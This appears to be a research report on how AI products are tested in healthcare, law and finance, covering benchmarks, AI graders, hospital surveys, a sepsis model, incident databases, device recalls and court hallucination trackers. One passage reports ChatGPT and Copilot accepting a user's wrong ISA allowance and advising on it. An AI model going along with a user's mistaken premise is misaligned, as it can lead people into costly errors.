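The free answers scored worst, the opposite of what one would expect if forced choices were the cause. But in every free answer marked as a failure, the advice was to be seen the same day, which graders had to record as "24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no closer category. Many answers also depended on the patient first checking something, such as whether an inhaler was working. Conditional answers like these can't get full marks on a test with one message and one answer, even when they are sensible.

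In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format made an even bigger difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Across the full set of 60 vignettes, the six models scored within five points of each other on the original prompt, so the choice of format can matter more than the choice of model.

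None of this shows that ChatGPT Health is safe. It made one error on the same basic versions of the four vignettes, or 25%, and someone with a worsening asthma attack should not have to find the right wording. The way the researchers scored free text also does not explain its inconsistent suicide banner. But the 52% is a poor baseline for measuring progress. If a later version scored 20%, the model could be credited only if the testers were known to have used the same cases and answer format. In July 2026, OpenAI began offering users in the United States a fuller version that connects to medical records, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

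### AI models as graders

Most research teams can't pay doctors to read thousands of AI replies, so they often have a language model grade them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies that did this, most often with an OpenAI model. When researchers compared the models' grades with experts' grades, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

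Known biases may lead graders to favour longer answers, the first answer of a pair, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from related models. Researchers can reduce some of these effects by shuffling the order of answers, hiding which model wrote each one, controlling for length and combining several graders. Combining graders helps less if they learned from similar data and share blind spots.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues checked their graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also two of the models under test. The two gave different labels to 11.5% of free-text answers. The researchers then picked 24 answers, many of them difficult, and had a doctor label them without seeing the graders' labels. The doctor gave a usable label to 23 and matched both graders on only 4. When the researchers followed up, the doctor mostly agreed with at least one grader about what the answer had recommended.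 The doctor disagreed with the benchmark about how urgent the case was, and another doctor might have agreed with the benchmark.

Even an unbiased grader can understate progress on rare mistakes. Suppose 4% of a model's answers contain a dangerous error. The grader catches three-quarters of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers, so it flags 7.8% of all answers. If the next model halves the dangerous errors to 2%, the grader flags 6.4%, a drop of less than a fifth. This may be part of what OpenAI means by a noise ceiling.

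A grader also can't detect an error if the evidence for it is outside the text. For example, it can detect that a note contradicts a transcript, but not that the patient misremembered a dose. Testing a sector product therefore requires people who know the work to check a sample of the grader's decisions.

### A developer and a clinic chain test together

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the use of an AI tool with real patients at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Employees of OpenAI and Penda carried out the study together. Penda had built the tool on GPT-4o. It read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible safety problem that the clinician had to look at before continuing.

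The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others worked without it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups, though most people who visit such clinics get better anyway.

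At first, clinicians ignored many of the red signals. Penda responded by coaching them, having respected colleagues promote the tool, and giving each clinician feedback on how they were using it. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell from more than a third to about a fifth. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the workflow and from work that only the deployer could do.

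The results call for some caution because both OpenAI and Penda wanted the tool to succeed, although outside doctors did the rating. The tool also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The arrangement is more interesting than the exact percentages, because OpenAI couldn't have seen the ignored signals in its own logs and Penda couldn't have built the model. Their interests also overlapped enough for each to contribute, which may not happen between a developer with thousands of customers and an ordinary clinic.

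Good results in one place may also not carry over to another. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI in real use, mostly systems that read scans and other diagnostic data. In the country or city where they were developed, the systems were right 82.9% of the time and human practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere, the systems were right 74.1% of the time and practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies stop at January 2024 and mostly predate language models, which learn from far broader data. But an AI scribe whose training data lacked local drug names or accents could fail in much the same way, which is one reason for hospitals to test products themselves.

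### Legal research and drafting

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues from Stanford and Yale, is the most careful test of commercial legal AI products, but it is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools retrieve cases and statutes from a legal database and give them to a language model to write the answer. Some vendors had advertised this method as a way to eliminate invented citations.

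The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieving sources from a legal database reduced hallucinations, but it also produced a less obvious error, where the tool cites a real case but misreports what the court decided, which a lawyer won't catch by checking only that the case exists.

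Running such a test required access from the vendors. Thomson Reuters at first refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they could not include it until the company changed its position.

Vals AI, an AI evaluation company, published a newer comparison in October 2025. It tested three specialist legal products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without AI on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools but scored 70% on the quality of its sources, compared with their average of 76%.

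The two studies used different questions and scoring, so the difference between their results does not measure progress. They do suggest that by 2025 a general product with web search had caught up with specialist legal products on accuracy, which fits strong transfer, while the choice of sources still benefited from specialist work. Vals included only vendors that agreed to take part, and LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were not among them. Companies that expect a poor score can decline, so the average across all legal products may well be lower.

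Randomised trials with law students allow a closer comparison of models, because Daniel Schwarcz worked on both of the main trials. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave GPT-4 to some of 60 students for four legal tasks. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task.

The later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), assigned 127 students to work with o1-preview (an OpenAI model more advanced than GPT-4), with Vincent AI (a legal product with retrieval), or without AI. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, and o1-preview deepened the students' analysis, which GPT-4 had not done consistently. But o1-preview also led to some invented material in the finished work. Students using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without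 AI.

In that trial, the stronger general model improved the reasoning, and the legal product built around a model kept errors down. If both patterns hold more widely, a law firm that replaces a legal product with a stronger general model could get better arguments but also more of the false citations that have embarrassed lawyers in court. However, the participants were students working under time limits, with no client or supervising partner, and o1-preview is several generations old.

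### Financial analysis, lending and advice

Tests of financial analysis show clear gains between models. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) has 537 questions like those a junior analyst would answer. Vals AI developed it with outside experts, including staff at a large bank. The model has to search company filings, find the right figures and do the calculation. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right.

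Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.3% on the test, against 44.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, released four months earlier. Both models are long out of date. The share of wrong answers fell by about a fifth without any work by banks. These are also the errors that a deployer is best placed to catch, because an analyst can check a figure against the filing.

Bias in lending is harder to see because it can be present even when no single decision looks wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. They asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

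With the main model tested, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. The gap was largest with GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost absent with a 2023 version of GPT-4. When the researchers added an instruction to decide without bias, the gap in approvals nearly disappeared.

This error depends on both the model and the product built on it. A lender's choice of model makes a large difference, but so does one sentence that any application builder could add at no cost. Somebody has to run the comparison to learn that the sentence is needed, and run it again after each change of model. The study tested general models with a simple prompt, and no lender should be making decisions that way. Its results are weak evidence about the more restricted systems that banks use.

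Errors in ordinary financial advice can start with the user, as they can in medicine. In November 2025 the member-funded British consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and other subjects to six AI tools. One question was how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the limit was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

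A test that stated the correct allowance would have missed this failure, since both tools could probably have given the right limit if asked. An adviser has to notice what the client has misunderstood, but most financial benchmarks don't test for that because they use well-formed questions about company accounts. Putting one question to six products illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is, and the evidence on unsuitable advice is much thinner than the evidence on medical triage.

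### Faults between components

A fault may also come from how a product's components interact. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call the chain of effects from one component to the next a cascade. They object that tests of a model miss what the other components do to its inputs and outputs, and that tests of a whole product can reveal a bad result without showing where it came from.

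One example is a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and working late, and an outside service reads the combined text and predicts a crisis. The language model then receives a crisis plan and writes a response that fits it, so a moment of stress becomes a formal report to the employer. The model did what the plan required, the database supplied genuine messages, and the crisis detector might have scored well on a test with ordinary messages.

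The same thing could happen in a medical scribe. Suppose the speech recogniser transcribes "don't continue the tacrolimus" as "continue the tacrolimus", and the language model summarises the transcript faithfully. A checker that compares the note with the transcript would approve the note, because the two match. The checker could have an excellent score on its own benchmark and still miss this error, because it relies on the speech recogniser's output. A better language model wouldn't help either, unless it detected that the instruction made no sense for this patient.

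Such faults limit how well anyone can estimate transfer from model scores alone. The discount that economic models apply to a developer's safety work depends on what else is in the product, so it isn't fixed for medicine or law. A stronger AI model may even make the product worse, for example if it writes a more convincing note from a bad transcript and the doctor reads the note less carefully.

Neumann and Singh want audits that follow an input through the whole chain, in addition to the existing tests. One practical way would be to record what each component passes on, then change one component and rerun the same cases. The amount of testing grows quickly. An AI scribe with two speech recognisers, three language models and four note templates has 24 combinations, so a test with 500 consultations would produce 12,000 notes to grade. Each new language model would add another eight combinations.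 Even then, the tests would leave out the settings, accents and habits of particular hospitals.

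## What hospitals, banks and law firms check

The best evidence on how many institutions test AI products on their own data comes from American hospitals. Their national association surveys them on information technology every year, and in 2023 it began asking whether they evaluate their AI.

The published answers on evaluation cover only predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of falling or missing an appointment. Most of this software doesn't use a foundation model. The answers show how much experience hospitals have testing AI, but not whether they test their AI scribes.

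### Testing one model or most of them

About 65% of hospitals in the 2023 survey used predictive models connected to their electronic health records. Of these, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to MedTech Dive. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports much higher rates for 2024, with 82% evaluating models for accuracy, 74% evaluating them for bias and 79% monitoring them after introducing them.

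Most of that jump comes from a change in what the researchers counted. The 2024 figures include every hospital that evaluated at least one model. The 2023 figures nearly match the brief's numbers for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, so they seem to include only those hospitals.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | Any model, 2023 | Any model, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
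|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored after introduction | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% |

A hospital that has tested one of its 20 models counts the same in the "any model" columns as a hospital that has tested all 20. That measure also had little room to rise. In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, so only about 3% said they had tested none of their models. The stricter measure rose by 8 points for accuracy and 13 points for bias, which suggests that hospitals that already tested some of their models began testing more of them.

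Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey and got somewhat lower figures, probably in part because they also included hospitals whose models weren't connected to the health record. They found that 65.6% of hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, 52.9% evaluated them for bias and 53.3% monitored them. All three were done for most or all models at 46.7% of hospitals. Another 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models, though some of these hospitals may have tested a few.

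Neither measure reflects the quality of the tests. A hospital that looked through 20 old cases and one that ran a year-long study could both report that they had evaluated a model. In late 2025, the market research firm Black Book asked 182 hospital leaders whether they could produce a complete AI audit trail for a regulator or insurer within 30 days. Only 22% said yes, according to Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* (2025). The sample was small and an audit trail covers more than test results, but the answers suggest that many hospitals' evaluations are informal.

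### What a local test found in a sepsis model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital.

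The Michigan team measured how well the model ranked patients using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The team measured 0.63, which means the model ranked such pairs wrongly more than a third of the time.

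About 66 of every 1,000 stays at Michigan involved sepsis. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model would flag about 181 of those 1,000 stays, including 22 with sepsis, and miss the other 44 sepsis cases.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the university's researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by repeating their suspicion.

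A test at one hospital may be a poor guide to how a model will perform at the next. In a later study of nine hospitals in a single network, the AUROC of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Local tests can also confirm a vendor's figures. Patel and colleagues combined studies of several Epic models and got 0.79 for the model that predicts patient deterioration, against Epic's 0.80, but 0.76 for the model that predicts death, against Epic's 0.89.

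In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model that dealt with some of the criticisms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. It beat the original at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

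Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 to catch that 60%, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients, even though the model was sound. A hospital therefore needs local data to find out whether a model is good and, if it is, to decide how to use it.

The public criticism of the first version probably helped hospitals that had never tested it, because Epic improved the product for everyone. But the criticism didn't oblige hospitals to switch, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out.

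### What a local evaluation costs

Hospitals seldom publish what their evaluations cost. One exception is a Stanford study by Lu and colleagues (2022), which checked the reliability and fairness of two models, one from Epic and one from Stanford, that identify patients who may be near the end of life. The work took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. At $100 an hour, that is $11,500 for both models. Stanford already had data scientists and well-organised records, and a hospital without them would pay more.

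Checking an AI scribe takes more of doctors' time because someone has to compare each note with what the doctor and patient said. If that takes 20 minutes a note, an audit of 565 notes, like Fox and colleagues', would take about 190 hours. At $150 an hour for a clinician, the reading alone would cost around $28,000. The hospital would also have to repeat at least part of the audit each time the model changed.

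These sums are small for a large health system but not for a small hospital. In Black Book's survey, large systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety. The median for small hospitals was 2.3%. Advisory Board doesn't give the budgets in dollars. If a small hospital's budget were $500,000, it would have $11,500 for AI, enough for only the Stanford audit. A large system with a $10 million budget would have $680,000.

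Hospitals face obstacles besides money. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Paige Nong and the other researchers behind the 2023 figures suggested some hospitals may skip thorough evaluation because they underestimate the harm, lack technical skills, have no financial incentive or think that nobody requires it. Concentrated investment in AI developers could make skilled staff more expensive, but it has little to do with the other reasons. In Black Book's survey, hospital leaders most often cited poor documentation from vendors as a barrier to an audit (41%).

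### The hospitals that fall behind

Independent hospitals are far less likely than hospitals in a larger system to evaluate all or most of their predictive models. The table gives the shares reported by Chang and colleagues.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
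| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and members of hospital systems grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. Testing rose by about 10 points at system members and fell by 3 at independent hospitals. That fall could easily be chance, since only 460 independent hospitals answered in 2024 and 37% of those used predictive AI, but there is no sign that their testing improved.

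Belonging to a health system matters more than size. Large hospitals were only 9 points ahead of small ones in checking accuracy in 2024, probably because a small hospital in a chain can rely on specialists at head office, which also saves money. The survey accepts an evaluation on data from the whole system, but an average could hide a hospital where a model does barely better than chance. The sepsis model's performance varied widely among nine hospitals in one network.

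Hospital chains also make the national figures less certain than the number of hospitals suggests. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported evaluating most models for accuracy, 83% reported evaluating most for bias, and 81% reported monitoring them. These figures are so similar that I suspect a few large companies gave the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, one decision at a head office could noticeably change the national figures.

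### Generative AI arrived before the test results

Hospitals have since quickly adopted generative AI, which writes text and usually runs on a foundation model. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% the year before. This somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the earlier figure covers only AI connected to the health record. By that narrower definition, use rose from 32% to 61%. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals.

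The hospitals that checked their predictive models most thoroughly weren't the first to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues counted how many of three kinds of checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital did for most of its predictive models. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that did one kind were already using generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Hospitals that did all three often planned to start within a year. They may have wanted more evidence first, but a survey taken at one time can't show why they waited.

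The choice of records vendor seems to have mattered more. In 2024, 49% of Epic's customers were using generative AI, compared with 16% of its rival Oracle's. A hospital can turn on a feature its records vendor offers even if it has no one who knows how to test it.

By 2025 about 12% of hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so they had no predictive models in use to practise testing on. Critical access hospitals, which are small, remote and specially funded, were still less likely than others to use predictive AI. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted for other differences between hospitals, they found no clear gap for generative AI. Poorer hospitals may therefore be catching up faster in using AI than in checking it.

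The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a separate question on what share of generative AI tools a hospital has evaluated for accuracy and bias and monitored in use. Richwine and colleagues' paper on that survey covers adoption but not evaluation. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders found significant gaps in validation and testing environments, but the survey has too few respondents to give reliable national percentages.

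### Banks

Banks' model risk management requires someone who didn't build a model to review it before the bank relies on it. Chang and colleagues see a parallel in hospitals, 74% of which said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. But sharing the task among several groups doesn't make any of them independent. A hospital committee may include the doctor who asked for the software, whereas a bank's validators normally report to different managers from the people who want to use the model.

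Surveys of banks provide more information about their procedures than about how many AI products they have tested. In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's main financial regulators, published a survey of 118 financial firms. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 84% had someone accountable for how they managed it. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely.

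The firms linked this mainly to buying AI from outside suppliers, which provided a third of the uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. When a bank builds its own credit model, its validators can read the code and inspect the training data. With a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, they can mostly just test inputs and examine the outputs. Foundation models accounted for 17% of the uses in 2024, and the share is probably much higher now.

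Some of the banks' methods also work better on older models. About 81% of the firms that used AI had some way of explaining its results, often by calculating how much each input contributed. This calculation is useful when a model rejects a loan application on the basis of 30 numbers, but much less so when a language model summarises a 40-page loan file and leaves out a debt. A validator would do better to compare a sample of summaries with the files.

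In 2024 Singapore's financial regulator reviewed how selected banks manage AI. Most had independent reviewers check higher-risk AI before it went into use, and had the developers' colleagues check lower-risk AI. Australia's securities regulator examined 624 uses of AI at 23 financial firms that year and found that nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. Firms can therefore check a model's accuracy thoroughly without doing much to check how it treats people, much as American hospitals test for accuracy more often than for bias.

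### Law firms

Law firms mostly check AI by having a lawyer review what it wrote. The best-known surveys cover lawyers' use of AI, their concerns and their firms' policies, but include little about whether anyone tested the product first. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents said their firm used AI, up from 11% a year earlier, and about three-quarters were concerned about its accuracy. In a 2025 survey of lawyers and other professionals by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, about half said their organisation had no policy on generative AI, and nearly two-thirds had received no training in it.

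Reviewing each answer can catch a false citation before it reaches a judge, which no advance test can do. But it takes a lot of time, and lawyers don't know which answers need the closest checking. If a firm's lawyers ask an AI product 10,000 research questions a year and spend ten minutes checking each answer, they spend almost 1,700 hours on checking. A test with 200 questions might take another 200 hours, and could show that the product is reliable on contract law but often misreports employment cases. The lawyers could then spend more of their checking time on employment questions.

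Some of the largest firms do test products. Allen & Overy, a London firm since merged with an American one, began a trial of Harvey in late 2022 in which about 3,500 of its lawyers asked some 40,000 questions. The trial assessed how useful the product was but did not measure its error rate. Linklaters, another London firm, wrote 50 hard questions on English law and has published general models' scores on them. Its lawyers gave the best model 4.4 out of 10 in 2023 and 6.4 in early 2025. Small firms can read those results, but few could afford to produce their own. In a 2025 survey by the legal software company 8am, 39% of firms with more than 50 lawyers used generative AI, about twice the share among smaller firms.

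Banks seem to check AI most formally, followed by hospitals, while law firms rely most on individual professionals. This ranking is tentative because the survey questions differ so much. If it is right, differences in regulation are the most likely explanation, since all three sectors buy from the same few developers. Regulators have required banks to validate models for years, while a law firm can usually treat AI output like a draft from a junior colleague.

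### Did checking rise as investment concentrated?

Accuracy checks on predictive AI kept pace with its use in American hospitals between 2023 and 2024. The share of all hospitals that used such AI without evaluating most of it for accuracy fell from about 24% to about 21%, even though more hospitals were using it. If investment in foundation models drew money or staff away from this work, the loss didn't stop the work from growing.

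This is only weak evidence against crowding out. Testing might have grown faster if AI developers hadn't been hiring so many of the people who can do it. A forthcoming federal rule requiring records vendors to disclose more about their predictive tools may also have prompted some hospitals to start testing. Two years of data can't separate these influences.

Part of the rise may not be real. Nong and colleagues warned that hospitals might overstate their evaluation because of public concern about biased AI, a concern that may have grown between the surveys. The response rate also fell from 58% to 51%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers adjust for this by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but small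 rural hospitals with staff free to fill in a long questionnaire may also have more staff free to test software, so the weighted results may still overstate testing. The paper also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%, which is hard to reconcile with a large improvement in oversight.

A better comparison would follow the same hospitals over time. Huang and colleagues' data contain 4,055 responses from 2,562 hospitals, so about 1,500 hospitals must have answered in both years. If those hospitals each evaluated more of their models in 2024, a change in who responded couldn't explain the rise. The American Hospital Association sells the data for individual hospitals, including the 2025 survey, so researchers could add a year and check whether the same hospitals test their generative AI as often as their older models. The association is asking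 about AI again this year (American Hospital Association, 2026).

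## What incident records show

Incident records describe failures that have already happened, while surveys show only how many hospitals say they test their AI. But a failure enters a record only if somebody notices it, realises that AI was involved and reports it. When a lawyer cites a case that AI invented, the opposing lawyer will usually do all three. A patient who gets a slightly wrong dose, or a borrower who pays slightly too much interest, may never notice the error.

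### Databases that cover every sector

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors group the reports into numbered incidents, which include near misses. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1,828.

That total depends a good deal on what the editors choose to research. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July. At least a dozen come from Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because reports of faked election videos there led Atherton to search back through the local press. Of the first 122 incidents, nine concern AI errors in court filings or rulings. One concerns a product used on patients, a navigation system for sinus surgery that allegedly contributed to a stroke. None concerns a decision by a bank or lender. Many incidents involve money, mostly because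 scams are the largest group, with 27 incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects news stories and uses AI to label them. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Hazards are things that could plausibly lead to harm, and they include Elon Musk's latest warning about human extinction. Four recent entries under financial services covered a British minister's advice to keep two bank accounts, warnings from the Swiss regulator and the Danish central bank, and a forecast that asset prices would collapse, but none described a bank's AI making a mistake.

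The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a version of the tracker with about 1,500 incidents. The classifications involve a lot of judgment. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

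Sector totals from these databases are therefore rough at best. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the sectors with the most incidents, using a classification from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The list includes health and social work, transport, retail and law enforcement, but not finance or legal services.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the two main databases with a third, AIAAIC. After they removed duplicates and OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, 9,001 incidents remained. They could match 1,901 of these to filings that the companies involved had made to the American securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901.

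This leaves journalists as the main source, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) confirms that all three databases rest on public news reports. Newspapers will cover a chatbot that tells a student to die, but they are unlikely to hear about an AI scribe that wrote down the wrong dose, especially if a pharmacist caught the error.

### Device reports and recalls

Medicine has an official system for reporting faulty devices. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. But these reports often omit whether AI played a part. Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices in 2024 and judged that 108 might involve the AI, while another 148 contained too little information to tell.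 Most AI scribes aren't regulated as devices, so this system seldom records their errors.

Recalls are easier to count because the FDA publishes them by device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) cover nearly the same set of devices.

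| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices lasted less than 458 days |
| Recall risk when clinical evidence was missing | 2.8 times the odds (range 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the hazard (range 0.84 to 3.52) |

The last row bears most directly on domain evaluation. In the first study, devices with no reported clinical validation were clearly more likely to be recalled. The second study's best estimate points the same way, but its range includes 1, which would mean no difference. The two teams classified evidence differently and used different statistical methods. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the first study's numbers. Missing validation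 probably raises the risk of recall, but nobody has measured the increase well.

The early recalls fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues estimate that the share of recalls in the first year was about double the rate for all devices that reached the market through the same 510(k) route, which doesn't require a manufacturer to test the device on people first. Of the 182 recall events they counted, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical test might catch.

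In the same study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner, and they call for more research. But the gap is weaker evidence of a safety problem than it looks. Public companies may sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. They may also have larger departments for tracking complaints, whereas a company that never checks its product may have no recalls. The statistical model adjusted for validation, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for how many units were in use.

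We can also learn little from these devices about products built on foundation models. Most of the devices analyse scans or other measurements, and by the end of 2024 the FDA had not authorised any device based on a large language model.

#### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has run a free, confidential channel for reporting device problems since 1972. In August 2026 it extended the channel to errors by AI tools, including those caught before they reached a patient. The channel now covers scribes and chatbots, which are mostly absent from the FDA's reports. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and can warn manufacturers and other hospitals.

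ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of whom work in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, and busy doctors who don't specialize in patient safety would probably have trouble telling too.

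Voluntary reports have long missed many incidents. TechTarget cites data from the US health department's inspector general showing that about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that ECRI attributes some of this underreporting to a "culture of blame" among healthcare workers. A doctor who reports a scribe's mistake may also have to admit to signing the note.

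Direct monitoring could avoid some of these problems. In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in everyday hospital use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He gave no timetable or budget, and ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part. The extended reporting network had begun to receive AI reports, but he did not say how many.

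### Invented citations in court

Law has the best count of incidents of the three sectors, largely thanks to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. In April 2025 he started *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

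Most of the people caught were representing themselves. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database in October and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases, of which 64 involve self-represented people, 18 involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns against using these figures to compare how often each group makes mistakes. Judges may also examine a filing more closely when it comes from someone without legal training.

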